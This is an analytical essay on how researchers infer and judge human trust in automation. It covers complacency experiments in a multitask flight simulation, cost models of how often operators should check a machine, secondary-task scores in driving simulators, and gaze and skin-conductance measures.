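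The 24 participants did three tasks at once on a single screen. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level, and watched four gauges. When a gauge's pointer moved away from its normal position, an automated system usually turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the pointer and press a key. If the participant didn't do so within ten seconds, the fault disappeared.

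Each participant completed twelve ten-minute blocks over four sessions, with sixteen malfunctions in each block. In the first ten blocks, the automation caught fourteen malfunctions per block (87.5%) for some participants and nine (56.25%) for others. For the rest, it alternated between these two levels from one block to the next. In the last two blocks, it caught none. The researchers had told all participants that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it, but also that they should concentrate on the other two tasks.

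The participants whose automation had constant reliability and those whose automation had varying reliability did not differ significantly in how many failures they detected in the first block, but they did in all eleven later blocks. Detection soon passed 80% in the varying-reliability group, while in the constant-reliability group it stayed low and improved only partly after the automation had stopped working altogether. The constant-reliability group was able to do the task, since both groups had detected most malfunctions during practice, when they watched the gauges without automation.

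*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gives a fuller account, covering two experiments with 40 people in total. The large difference between constant and varied reliability began at about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently under both conditions. So constant reliability did not make the failures hard to see or make people drowsy. It affected detection only when other tasks competed with the gauges for attention, as secondary tasks do in driving studies.

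The comparison between the two constant levels bears most directly on calibration. One machine missed an eighth of all malfunctions and the other nearly half, yet their users did not differ significantly in how many of these failures they caught. If detection reflects trust, users' trust barely differed between machines whose reliability differed by 31 percentage points. But this is weak evidence that the two groups performed equally well, because the 24 participants were spread over four schedules (two with constant reliability and two that alternated, starting high or low), and those with the better machine had only two failures to catch in each block.

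The design may also have hidden the difference in reliability between the two machines from the participants. If they missed a failure, nothing showed them later that it had happened, because the green light stayed on and the pointer soon went back. If someone with the worse machine saw all nine of its corrections in a block but caught only two of its seven failures, they would have seen it work nine times out of eleven, or 82% of the time, when its true figure was 56%. Someone with the better machine who caught one failure out of two would have seen it work fourteen times out of fifteen, or 93%. The two machines would then have seemed much more alike than they were. For participants who trusted the worse machine too much, the only mistake may have been forgetting that they had not seen every failure.

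Trust was not necessarily the cause, however. In their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues infer complacency from missed failures, without trust ratings to support the inference. In an earlier experiment in the same report, they fully automated one of the three tasks at a time, added small deviations to the automation's work, and later asked participants which ones they had noticed. Participants reported 50% of the deviations in tracking, 40% in watching the gauges and 25% in fuel management. The researchers call this supervision adequate for the first two tasks and less so for the third. They give no standard for adequacy, so it is unclear whether someone who notices half of the deviations is complacent or busy.

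### How often an operator should check

The main objection Moray and Inagaki (2000) raised to research on complacency was that an operator with several displays cannot look at all of them at once, so even one who divides attention perfectly will miss some failures. A missed failure therefore proves complacency only if the operator checked less often than was optimal. They also objected to the moral tone of the word, writing that "to claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator" (quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance), when the real fault may lie in the design of the system.

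Investigators do apply the label "complacency" freely. Aerossurance reports that Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch reviewed accidents and near misses among track workers since 2005 and found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of them. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many uneventful shifts would fit the same description.

A simple model shows what it means to check optimally. It is an illustration, not Moray and Inagaki's own calculation. Suppose that an operator checks a machine every T minutes and that each check costs c in lost attention to other work. Failures occur at a rate of r per minute, and each one does k of harm for every minute that it goes unnoticed. A failure begins, on average, halfway between two checks, so it lasts T/2 minutes before the operator finds it. The total cost per minute is then

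c/T + (r × k × T)/2

The first term falls as the interval grows, because the operator checks less often, and the second term rises, because failures last longer. The total is lowest where the two are equal:

best T = √(2c / (r × k))

Suppose an operator loses 1 unit for each check and 20 units for each minute a failure lasts. If the machine fails once in 1,000 minutes, the operator should check every 10 minutes. If failures are 100 times rarer, at once in 100,000 minutes, the best interval is 10 times as long, or 100 minutes.

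An operator who follows this rule will take 50 minutes on average to notice a failure of the better machine, compared with 5 minutes for the worse one. That is the right amount of checking for the better machine, and average losses from its failures are a tenth of those from the worse one. But an investigator who looked only at the day of a failure would see an operator who had ignored a broken machine for most of an hour.

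Some intervals between checks are too long under the model. Suppose the better machine's operator reasons that a hundredfold fall in failures justifies checking a hundredth as often, and so checks every 1,000 minutes. The cost per minute is then about 0.10 units, five times the minimum of 0.02. An operator who keeps checking every 10 minutes, as if nothing had improved, incurs exactly the same cost, but only the operator who checks too little will appear in an accident report.

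Calculations of this kind predate the dispute about complacency. *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (Sheridan, 1970) gave a way to calculate how long a supervisor should wait between looks at a process to get the highest payoff. The same reasoning now applies to AI agents that carry out a task in many steps. In one sixteen-step example in *When Should Users Check?* (2025), it is best to check at nearly every step when each step is 70% reliable or worse, and only once, at the end, when each is 99% reliable.

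Researchers who compare people with such a standard sometimes find that people check too often. *Supervisory sampling and control* describes an experiment in which people had to predict a fluctuating signal and were penalized both for looking at it and for predicting it wrongly. They tended to avoid long intervals between looks even when a long interval was best. The task involved no automation to distrust, so people can evidently check too often for reasons unrelated to trust.

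Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, applied a cost model to the cockpit task. In their model, the best way to check the gauges did not depend on the automation's reliability. When they applied the model to data from earlier experiments, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored at a higher cost than the other participants. But these people's monitoring became more efficient over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson consider inconsistent with complacency.

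The ten-second limit may explain why reliability should make no difference, despite the square-root formula above. Someone who checks the gauges every ten seconds will catch every failure, so checking more often gains nothing. Checking half as often takes half the effort and catches half as many failures, so the best policy is either to check every ten seconds or not to check at all. A ten-minute block contains 60 ten-second checks. With the 87.5% machine, they catch two failures, so they are worth making if one missed failure is at least 30 times as bad as the effort of one check. With the 56.25% machine, they catch seven, and the threshold falls to about nine times. Anyone who thinks a missed failure is worse than 30 checks should therefore watch both machines equally closely.

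On this interpretation, a well-calibrated person could detect failures equally often with the better and the worse machine, so equal detection is no longer a sign of poor resolution. The low detection rate is a separate issue, since a person who checked every ten seconds would have missed nothing. Whether participants should have checked that often depends on how bad a missed failure was compared with a lapse in tracking, which the instructions did not specify.

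The best defense of the complacency account comes from the other two tasks. Participants whose automation varied in reliability caught many more failures, yet their tracking and fuel management were not significantly worse. If they could watch the gauges more closely without doing noticeably worse elsewhere, the participants whose automation had constant reliability presumably could have too, and were checking too little. This counts strongly against the idea that they were merely busy, but it is not conclusive, because 24 people may be too few to reveal a small loss in tracking, and closer watching may take effort that the scores don't measure.

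Bagheri and Jamieson's finding about change over time weakens the complacency account less than they suggest, because people who begin by checking far too rarely can become more efficient and still check too rarely. But the finding is evidence against the common picture of an operator who starts out alert and slowly becomes less watchful because the machine is reliable. The 1992 results do not fit that picture well either. Detection was low throughout when reliability was constant, and the gap between the two conditions widened at least partly because people with varying reliability got better.

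Researchers need to record checking as well as detection to determine whether people check too little. *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) recorded both, using eye tracking to measure checking. Ninety-six people supervised three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. They divided their attention about equally among the displays, and their detection of failures was also mostly the same across the three reliability levels. The study concludes that people who monitor several displays trust them as a single system by default. Muir and Moray, by contrast, found from their operators' ratings that the operators trusted separate components separately.

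If the square-root rule applied to these displays, equal attention would be a clear error. The least reliable display failed six times as often as the most reliable one, so people should have checked it about 2.4 times as often. If failures disappeared after a short time, as in the cockpit task, equal attention could be right. The same gaze data would thus show poor calibration in one task and good calibration in the other. (Researchers continue to record gaze in this kind of cockpit simulation, most recently in a 2026 analysis of how predictably the eyes move between displays.)

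The 2019 study also found that people failed to notice the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms. Misses are harder to notice because they leave the display looking normal, whereas false alarms attract attention. A low detection rate can therefore result from the kind of failure the experimenter chose, even when trust is the same. Heavier workload also lowered detection, as the model would predict if each check takes more away from other tasks when people are busier.

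Response time is also an unreliable substitute for measuring trust. Griffiths and colleagues found that when people had to return to manual control after using highly capable automation, increased trust slowed them. For people whose trust was already high, each additional point on the trust scale added 9.79 seconds. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* tested for this effect again and found that trust had no impact on performance.

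People who have been shown to check a machine too rarely do not necessarily overtrust it. In the model, the best interval depends on the failure rate, the harm and the cost of a check, and an operator may be wrong about any of them. Someone who checks every 100 minutes when every 10 would be best may believe that the machine fails a hundred times less often than it does, which is overtrust. But an operator who knows the exact failure rate and thinks the harm is a hundred times smaller than it is will check at the same interval. Gemma Innes-Jones, whose work Aerossurance discusses, makes a similar distinction when she proposes replacing the word "complacency" with two questions: whether the person saw the risk, and whether the person saw it and accepted it. An experimenter can separate these explanations by paying participants fixed amounts for each failure caught and each minute of good tracking,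 and asking how often they expect the machine to fail. The payments set the costs needed to calculate the best interval, and the participants' estimates show whether those who check too rarely have misjudged the machine.

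## Secondary tasks in driving simulators

In the cockpit experiments, researchers counted the failures that people missed while they were busy with other tasks. In driving simulators, researchers often score the other task instead. The driver searches for shapes on a tablet while the car drives itself, and researchers take a high score as a sign that the driver trusts the car.

Attention is limited, so a driver who watches the road has less of it for anything else. A driver who trusts the car watches the road less, gives more attention to the tablet, and finds more shapes or finds them faster.

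Each step has some support, but each can fail. In *EEG-Based Neurocognitive Metrics May Predict Simulated and On-Road Driving Performance*, drivers in a simulator swerved more during a hard search task than during an easy one, so searching and driving compete for attention. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) describes trusting drivers as more likely to watch the road less, but people also look away because they are bored or an experimenter asked them to. The last step is the weakest, since a driver who stops watching the road may daydream instead of doing the secondary task.

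Automation can also free drivers' attention even if they don't trust it, because they no longer have to steer. According to *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, drivers complete secondary tasks more efficiently with automation than when driving manually. A better score with the automation on may therefore show only that the driver has less to do.

Even a score that reflected trust perfectly would show only how much the driver trusted the car. To judge whether that trust is well calibrated, a researcher also needs to know how much attention the car requires, as in the example of the driver who watches a video on the motorway.

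### Circles, letters and videos

Most of these experiments use some version of the Surrogate Reference Task, which the International Organization for Standardization specifies in *Road vehicles* (2019). The screen shows 51 light grey circles on a black background, one of which, the target, is larger than the rest. In the easy version the other circles are about half as wide as the target, and in the hard version they are more than nine tenths as wide. The driver finds the target, uses arrow keys to move a highlighted band over the part of the screen that contains it, and presses a third key to confirm. The next screen appears immediately, so drivers set their own pace and can look up whenever they like.

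ISO gives two scores, the percentage of screens that the driver solves correctly and the mean response time per screen. The response time runs from the moment a screen appears until the driver confirms an answer. Since a new screen always follows at once, every look at the road lengthens the response time. This makes the score useful for inferring trust, but researchers lose that benefit if they change the scoring.

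The ISO specification for the task helps laboratories check that they get comparable results when they test how much attention in-car devices take from the driver. ISO calls this check "calibration", but the word here refers to the laboratory's equipment and procedures, not to trust. ISO did not design the task to measure trust, and the specification contains reference values only for laboratories, so it includes no score at which a driver trusts a car too much.

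Some researchers use the same task to control drivers' attention rather than to measure their trust. *PADA-AD Test* (Schömig, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a standard test of how well drivers take back control. The researchers instruct drivers to search for circles continuously, so that everybody's attention is off the road when the takeover request comes. The obstacle appears in the simulation only at the moment of the request, so drivers who glance at the road earlier cannot see it in advance. Schömig and colleagues do not analyse the search scores as part of the test, though they suggest that researchers could use them to check that drivers were distracted. They report that drivers became very involved in the task. If an instruction can make almost anyone this engaged, engagement under such an instruction is poor evidence of trust.

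Drivers have no reason of their own to search for grey circles, so the researcher has to supply a motive, such as an instruction, points or money. More natural activities avoid this problem. Ebinger and colleagues chose YouTube because people might really watch videos in an automated car. But a video has no correct answers to count, so researchers who use one usually have to measure where the driver looks instead. Gaze doesn't always show what a driver is attending to, since a driver can stare at a video while worrying about the car, or listen to it while watching the road. Drivers also differ in how much they like the video, whereas presumably they all find the circles about equally dull.

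### Warnings, points and penalties

*Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (Petersen, Robert and colleagues, 2019) tested whether drivers trust a car more when it keeps them informed. Situational awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and being able to predict what comes next. Thirty drivers each made three drives of about ten minutes in a simulated car that kept its lane and speed. The car could not steer around stopped vehicles, and the researchers told the drivers so. Each drive included four stopped vehicles, two or three of them in the driver's lane.

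In one drive the car gave no messages. In another it announced "Stopped vehicle ahead". In the third it added either "No action needed" or "Take control now", depending on the lane. Meanwhile the drivers searched for a letter Q among many Os on a touchscreen. They earned one point for each search they completed, lost 15 if they came within 250 feet of a stopped vehicle before changing lanes, and lost 25 if they hit it or the car braked by itself. The highest scorers won cash.

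Mean trust was 27.8 without messages, 30.6 with the simple announcement and 31.3 with the added instruction. Drivers looked at the road 18% of the time without messages, 12% with the simple announcement and 12.5% with the added instruction. Both kinds of message thus raised trust and reduced the time drivers spent watching the road, which is consistent with the assumption behind inferring trust from secondary tasks, that drivers who trust the automation more watch the road less.

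The search scores fit less well. When Petersen and colleagues used trust and message condition together to predict the number of correct searches, neither had a significant effect. Trust became a significant predictor only when they allowed its effect to differ between the conditions, and it then made a clear difference mainly in the drives with full instructions. One reason may be that the messages gave drivers little extra time to search. Drivers spent 82% of their time looking away from the road without messages and 88% with them. Even if they put all the extra time into searching, they could have completed only about 7% more searches. Differences in how fast people find letters could easily hide an effect that small.

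The timing of takeovers didn't follow the ratings either. After a stopped vehicle appeared, drivers waited an average of 9.9 seconds to take over with full instructions, 9.1 seconds without messages and 8.0 seconds with the simple announcement. By this measure, drivers trusted the car least with the simple announcement, although their ratings were nearly as high as with full instructions. Perhaps the announcement made them look up and act, while the full instructions gave them a later cue to wait for.

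Petersen and colleagues treat greater trust as an improvement because it lets drivers concentrate on other work, which is reasonable here because the messages were always right. The messages didn't make the car drive better, but drivers could rely on it for warnings, so the system as a whole could do more and deserved more trust. Trust ratings therefore rose as they should have, but they don't show whether trust rose enough.

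The points allow a rough answer, at least for behaviour. Drivers completed about 145 searches in a ten-minute drive, or one every four seconds, so a 25-point penalty cancelled the points from about 100 seconds of searching. A stopped vehicle came into view about 14 seconds before the car reached it, and drivers had to change lanes about 2.5 seconds before that point to avoid a penalty. A driver without messages who looked up for one second in every eight would spend 12.5% of the drive watching the road and complete about 18 fewer searches, but would see every stopped vehicle in time and avoid 50 to 75 points in penalties. Full instructions made those regular looks unnecessary, but drivers reduced their watching by only 5.5 percentage points, less than half of what the messages made possible.

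That might be a sign of distrust, but a sensible person might do the same on a first drive with a warning system that, for all they knew, could miss something. The calculation also assumes that a look takes one second. It is mainly useful for showing that a secondary task with fixed rewards and penalties gives researchers a standard for how much watching was worthwhile, which a count of searches alone does not. However, a prize for the highest scorers weakens this standard because it encourages gambling. A driver who expects to finish in the middle has little to lose by ignoring the road.

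### When the warnings are sometimes wrong

An experiment can show that trust follows capability only if capability changes. Azevedo-Sa, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *How internal and external risks affect the relationships between trust and driver*, varied capability and road visibility separately for 37 drivers. Petersen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Risk on Driver Trust in Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe an earlier stage of the set-up, with 36 drivers. The set-up closely resembled the experiment on messages. Drivers searched for Qs, earning one point per search and losing 25 points for a collision or emergency stop. The warnings were either always correct or wrong in three of ten encounters, and the road was either clear or foggy. Every driver experienced all four combinations.

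Drivers trusted the system more when its warnings were reliable, and with reliable warnings their trust also grew over time. Fog had no significant effect on trust. This is good evidence of resolution, because unreliable warnings made the system less capable, while fog did not change the accuracy of the warnings. If drivers had just felt uneasy in bad conditions, they would have lowered their ratings in the fog too.

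Azevedo-Sa and colleagues also found that trust improved search performance more when the warnings were reliable, and that it reduced how much drivers watched by a smaller amount when visibility was low. The same increase in trust can therefore come with a large change in the search score in one setting and a small change in another. Using a single formula to convert scores into trust is risky for this reason, even when a computer combines the score with other signals into a running estimate.

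The kind of error also matters. All the system's errors in this set-up were false alarms. A driver who knew this could safely keep searching until the next warning, then look up to check whether it was true. False alarms would waste some of the driver's time, but they gave no reason to watch the road between warnings. A system that missed three vehicles in ten would give a very strong reason to do so. A fall in the search score could therefore be appropriate with a "70% reliable" system that misses vehicles, but excessive with one that only gives false alarms.

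Earlier findings fit this reasoning. *Error Type, Risk, Performance, and Trust* (Zhao, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues, 2019) summarises two experiments in which misses harmed performance more on the secondary task and false alarms more on the main task. The researchers planned to compare the two kinds of error in the simulator with 80 drivers, deducting 5 points for an emergency stop instead of 25. With the lower penalty, drivers who trusted the car just as much would have had less reason to look up and might have scored higher on the search task. Search scores from experiments with different penalties therefore cannot be compared as measures of trust.

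### Drivers who choose their own activity

In *How the initial level of trust in automated driving impacts drivers' behaviour*, Manchon, Bueno and Navarro (2022) let drivers choose their own secondary tasks. They gave 90 people a questionnaire on trust in automated driving, sorted them into high-trust and low-trust groups, and invited the 20 people with the most extreme scores from each. These 40 drivers spent about half an hour in a simulated Level 4 car, which drove along a quiet motorway at up to 130 km/h. They could read, use their phones, listen to the radio or play games on a tablet. They couldn't take over the driving, because the researchers wanted everyone to experience the same events.

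The car met roadworks and a slow lorry, one after about ten minutes and the other about ten minutes later. Each time, it sounded an alert and showed a symbol five seconds beforehand, braked hard, and passed the obstacle without the driver's help. The researchers were as interested in the long, uneventful stretches between these events, when drivers could settle into whatever they wanted to do, as in the events themselves.

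Distrustful drivers spent 43.4% of their time watching the road, compared with 28.3% for trustful drivers, a statistically significant difference. They spent 50% of their time looking at other activities, compared with 62.8% for trustful drivers, but this difference was not significant. Watching the road therefore separated the groups better than the other activities did, although researchers who use secondary tasks rely on the activities. Drivers chose phones most often, followed by the tablet and reading. One trustful and one distrustful driver took up no activity, so judging trust by activity would have put them in the same category.

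Manchon and colleagues also found that the number of glances toward the driving environment (the road, mirrors and car displays) fell by 28% during the drive. Most of the drop came between the first and second ten-minute periods, when the time drivers spent looking there also fell. Glances toward other activities became 20% less frequent, but the total time spent looking at them did not change significantly, which suggests that each glance lasted longer. Gaze changed in much the same way in both groups. Drivers watched the road more around the roadworks and the lorry, then gradually went back to their activities.

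This may have happened because the drivers came to trust the car. Their mean rating of trust in the car's decisions, on a scale from 1 to 6, rose from 4.70 to 5.30 among trustful drivers and from 2.90 to 3.85 among distrustful ones. But Manchon and colleagues point out that drivers may also have grown used to the simulation. The simulated motorway was also monotonous, and half an hour of it would eventually lead most people to use their phones.

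The groups also differed in gender balance, which weakens the comparison between them. Fourteen of the 20 distrustful drivers were women, compared with six of the 20 trustful drivers, and the researchers' statistical model linked gender to gaze. That model included both gender and trust, but the averages of 43.4% and 28.3% are not adjusted for gender. The researchers could have avoided the problem by choosing equal numbers of men and women for each group.

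On the full nine-item questionnaire, trust rose by 0.77 points among distrustful drivers and by only 0.08 among trustful ones. Calibration would produce this pattern if the people furthest from the truth learned most, but so would selecting extreme scorers. Some people with very low scores will have answered on a bad day or misread a question, so their next score will tend to be higher whatever they experience. Very high scores will likewise tend to fall. A general rise of about 0.4 points, combined with a shift of about 0.35 points toward the average in each group, would give these results. On the single question about the car's decisions, the rise in trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

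Neither group needed to watch the road, since the car was Level 4 and handled everything it met. Trustful drivers therefore behaved more in line with its capability. But watching the road in a Level 4 car is not always a sign of distrust. Train passengers look out of the window without doubting the driver, and a person with nothing better to do loses nothing by watching the traffic.

### Four takeovers and a claim of calibration

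*From Overtrust to Distrust* (2025), a Korean experiment, tested 26 drivers, all students, with an average age of 23. They practised for five minutes in a simulated Level 3 car, including one takeover request, and then filled in TOAST, the nine-statement questionnaire on understanding and performance. Four more requests followed, always in the same order, for a broken-down vehicle, roadworks, a motorway exit and a pedestrian who stepped into the road. Drivers filled in TOAST again after each request.

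Between takeover requests, drivers tapped target circles on a tablet. The researchers told them to do this as well as they could while the car drove, and to take over as quickly as possible when they received a request. They paid every driver the same regardless of performance.

The researchers split the drivers at the median of their trust scores after practice. In the half with lower initial trust, mean trust rose after each of the first three requests, by a total of 1.37 points on the seven-point scale. In the other half, it rose significantly only after the first request, and the total rise by the third was 0.69 points. The researchers call this difference "diagnostic of trust calibration". Drivers also tapped more targets per second before the third request than before the first, and their takeover times did not change significantly. The researchers conclude that a short introduction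 can produce calibrated trust, which lets drivers get more done without making them detectably slower to take over.

The car's reliability never varied, however, so the experiment could not show whether trust would change with it. The researchers also had no measure of how much trust the car deserved. Trust may therefore have risen to the right level or past it, as in the on-road study by Beggiato and colleagues. The drivers themselves had little evidence of the car's reliability, because they experienced only five takeovers, including the one in practice. A car that fails to give one necessary warning in ten would still give all five warnings 59% of the time (0.9⁵ = 0.59).

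The convergence of the two groups is also weak evidence. People who judge the same car accurately should agree, but people can also agree on a wrong answer. As in the French experiment, some convergence would occur by chance, because the researchers used the first trust score both to form the groups and as the baseline for measuring change. Since four of TOAST's statements concern understanding, part of the rise may mean only that drivers had learned how the car signals for help.

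Comparing the two groups' tapping scores makes growing trust a less likely explanation for the improvement. From the first request to the third, the tapping rate rose by 0.046 targets per second, or nearly three targets a minute. If growing trust had caused this, drivers whose trust was still growing should have improved more. Between those two requests, trust rose significantly in the group that had started lower and did not change significantly in the other group, yet the two groups improved almost equally (p = 0.998 for the difference). The group with higher initial trust also did not tap significantly faster overall. With 13 drivers in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference, but practice is a simpler explanation, since people get better at finding circles with practice whether or not they trust the car.

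The main evidence for a link is a correlation of 0.431 between trust and tapping, which the researchers describe as an association across individuals and report with p < 0.001. That p-value is too small for 26 independent pairs of scores. The usual test statistic for a correlation r among n pairs is

t = r × √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

With r = 0.431 and 26 drivers, t is 2.34 and p is about 0.03. The analysis must therefore have included several pairs from each driver, presumably one per request, which would make 104. With that many pairs, p is indeed far below 0.001, but the test treats them as coming from 104 different people.

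Pooling also makes the correlation harder to interpret, because trust and tapping both rose during the session. Early pairs therefore tend to be low on both and late pairs high on both, which alone would produce a positive correlation even if trusting drivers tapped no faster than anyone else. The researchers could have tested separately whether drivers' average trust correlated with their average tapping scores, and whether, when a driver's own trust was higher, that driver tapped faster than their stage of practice would predict.

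Another problem is that the researchers divided the number of correct taps by the time drivers were engaged in the task, not by the total time. If watching the road counts as time off the task, this scoring removes the difference in behaviour from which they wanted to infer trust. For example, driver A taps 20 targets in 40 seconds and watches the road for the other 20 seconds of a minute, while driver B taps 30 in 60 seconds and never looks up. Both would score 0.5 targets per second, although driver A spent a third of the time checking the car.

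Dividing the number of targets tapped by the whole minute separates driver A from driver B, but it doesn't distinguish B from a driver who searches faster. Driver C in the table below, for example, watches the road as much as A and taps as many targets as B.

| | Driver A | Driver B | Driver C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets tapped in one minute | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Seconds on the task | 40 | 60 | 40 |
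| Seconds watching the road | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Targets per second on the task | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Targets per second of the whole minute | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Petersen and colleagues counted total correct searches, which would distinguish A from B but not B from C. The Korean score would distinguish C from the other two, but C's speed may have nothing to do with trust. ISO's mean response time also fails to separate B from C, since it is 2 seconds per screen for both, compared with 3 for A. Researchers can tell all three drivers apart only if they report time on the task and search speed separately.

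Measuring speed on the task may capture divided attention that a record of where drivers look would miss. A driver who is worried about the car may search more slowly even while looking at the tablet, because part of the driver's mind is still on the road. Some of the Korean drivers described something similar in interviews, saying that they could concentrate better on the circles as their trust grew. But they may equally well have noticed that they were getting better at the task and attributed this to trust because the experimenter had just asked them about trust five times.

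The evidence that takeovers were no slower is also limited, as the researchers acknowledge. Their 90% confidence interval for the change in reaction time from the first request to the fourth ran from −0.213 to 0.466 seconds, so drivers may have become anywhere from about a fifth of a second faster to nearly half a second slower. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 13 metres in 0.466 seconds. The researchers note that this delay would take up only 7% to 12% of the four to seven seconds drivers typically have, but could matter in an emergency.

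Apart from its width, the interval doesn't isolate the effect of trust. The first request involved a broken-down vehicle and the fourth a pedestrian, and people may well react faster to a pedestrian. Practice could also have made them faster. Either effect could have hidden a delay due to trust, so the comparison would remain uncertain even with many more drivers. (What a fast reaction says about trust in the first place is a separate difficulty.)

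### Separating trust from practice, motivation, instruction and boredom

Researchers can measure the effect of practice by having drivers do the secondary task alone, in a parked car, before and after the drive. Suppose a driver at first finds 0.60 targets per second while parked and 0.50 while the car drives, and by the end finds 0.66 and 0.55. The score during driving has risen by a tenth, but it is still 83% of the parked score. The improvement is then due to practice, and the car takes up as much of the driver's attention as before. Training drivers on the task until they stop improving would achieve much the same. Mixing the order of the takeover situations would separate the effect of a pedestrian from the effect of being the fourth trial.

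A parked baseline also controls for some differences in motivation, since a keen student will be keen in the parked car too. It doesn't correct for people trying harder or giving up as the session goes on. Fixed payments and penalties would keep the incentive constant and, unlike a prize for the best score, would not reward gambling.

Researchers could find out how much of the engagement comes from the instruction by telling half the drivers to do as well as possible on the tablet and letting the others decide for themselves. If the first group works hard regardless of what its members think of the car, its scores contain little information about trust. Letting everyone choose, as Manchon and colleagues did, avoids the instruction but makes boredom a greater concern. Researchers can test for boredom by varying how dull the road is while keeping the car equally reliable. Drivers who pick up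 their phones as soon as the scenery becomes monotonous are probably bored rather than more trusting of the car.

These controls would make a change in the score easier to attribute to trust, but whether the trust is appropriate depends on how it responds to the car's performance. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) reports a suitable experiment, in which researchers set the system's performance at 95%, 80% or 70%, led drivers to start with too much or too little trust, and recorded both ratings and behaviour. If drivers calibrate their trust, those who start too high and those who start too low should converge, and the level they reach should differ with the system's performance. Adding fixed payments to this design would also let researchers calculate how much time on the secondary task each system justified.

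Drivers can respond to a fall in capability only if they notice it. Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023), in *Under pressure*, exposed 38 people in a simulated Level 3 car to two screen failures while they worked on another task. In one, the turn signals silently disappeared from the displays, and in the other, a ransomware message took over the screen. Drivers stopped their secondary task more often after the ransomware attack. Those who carried on after the silent failure may have judged it harmless or not noticed it. Researchers therefore need to ask drivers whether they noticed a change before interpreting a steady secondary-task score as overtrust.

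## Where people look

When drivers search for circles as a secondary task, their score falls each time they look at the road, but it also falls if they are slow or lose interest. Researchers can avoid this confusion by recording where drivers look, using cameras in the car or eye-tracking glasses. As with secondary tasks, they assume that people who trust a machine check it less, and they still have to justify inferring trust from how much people check.

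### From eye movements to numbers

Researchers divide what a driver can see into areas of interest, such as the road, the mirrors and a phone, and record which area the driver is looking at in each moment. According to Kohn and colleagues, the main measures of trust are how often and how long people look at the area that shows what the automation is doing. They add that these looks are informative only when trust in the automation is relevant.

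Researchers choose how to divide the driver's view into areas. Manchon and colleagues used seven areas and recorded by hand which one the driver was looking at, ten times per second of video. One tablet in their simulator showed games, with symbols for the state of the automation in a strip along the left side. A look at the strip counted as watching the driving environment, while a look at the games a few centimetres away counted as another activity. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation*, used only four areas of equal size. Large areas are easier to code, but they can't distinguish a look at the car ahead from a look at an empty stretch of road.

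The rule for coding glances can matter as much as the boundaries. Manchon and colleagues found that drivers watched the road about 36% of the time, averaged over both groups, when every glance was counted. When they classified the same drives by activity, monitoring the driving environment took up only 21.9% of the time. This category included only periods when drivers did nothing else, so a glance up from a magazine would count as reading.

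Once researchers have defined the areas, they can calculate how often a driver looks at the road (monitoring frequency), what share of the time the driver spends looking at it, and how long each glance away lasts. The share is the frequency multiplied by the average length of a look, so drivers who look equally often can have very different shares. In the French experiment, the distrustful drivers' larger share evidently came from longer looks, since the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they looked at the driving environment.

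More frequent looks at the road can even mean less time spent watching it. In *Real-World Evaluation of the Impact of Automated Driving System Technology* (Morales-Alvarez, Marouf and colleagues, 2021), fourteen drivers sat in a car that drove itself along a straight test track. In one task they named the colours in which words appeared on a phone, and in another they felt for three screws in a bag of chocolate balls. At 30 km/h they looked up at the road about once every 4 seconds during the colour task but only once every 20 seconds during the search for screws. They looked up less often during the search because each look at the road lasted longer, 12.5 seconds on average compared with 0.9 seconds during the colour task.

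The length of glances away matters most for safety, and regulations for driver monitoring systems set limits on it. Suppose one driver looks at the road twelve times a minute for one second, and another looks four times a minute for three seconds. Both watch the road 20% of the time, but the first looks away for 4 seconds at a time and the second for 12. If the car fails at a random moment, the chance that this happens during a glance of length L, in a period of length T, is L/T, and the driver then looks up after L/2 on average. Adding up all the glances away gives

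average delay = (L₁² + L₂² + …) / (2T)

The delay is 1.6 seconds for the first driver and 4.8 seconds for the second. Because the glance lengths are squared, one very long glance can affect the delay more than many short ones, and the average glance length doesn't show this.

### Trust ratings and time spent watching

Kohn and colleagues cite Hergeth and colleagues (2016) for the view that gaze measures trust more directly than many other behaviours do. In the 2016 simulator experiment, 35 drivers worked on a visually demanding task while the car drove itself. Drivers who reported more trust tended to check the automation less often, and when trust rose during the session, checking fell. Hergeth and colleagues compared gaze with dispositional, situational and learned trust and found a consistent negative relationship overall.

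The demanding task makes this result more convincing in one respect. Each look at the road interrupted the driver's work, so drivers had a reason not to look up just for something to do, as people in a Level 4 car might. But the task also limits how far the result applies. When drivers choose their own activities, as in the French experiment, how often they look may be much less informative, because a driver who puts down a magazine and watches the road for five minutes is counted as looking once.

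The change during the session is harder to interpret. Comparing drivers with themselves removes stable differences in habit, but drivers also become more practised at the task and less curious about the simulator as the session goes on. The correlation could also be just as strong if every driver trusted the car too much.

*Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity* (Walker, Wang and colleagues, 2019) adds a second signal, the electrical activity of the skin, which increases as people sweat and so reflects arousal. Drivers who reported more trust monitored the road less, paid more attention to a secondary task and had lower skin activity. The two signals together predicted trust ratings better than either did alone. Adding a predictor never worsens a model's fit to the data used to build it, so this result would be more convincing if it held for drivers whose data the researchers had not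 used.

*Gaze behavior, skin conductance, and trust in automation* (Wang, 2018), a thesis by one of the same researchers, seems to describe the same experiment. Half the design varied the simulated car's capability, with one group given a car that drove perfectly and the other a car that drove poorly. Trust was higher in the group with the perfect car, and people who trusted their car more monitored it less.

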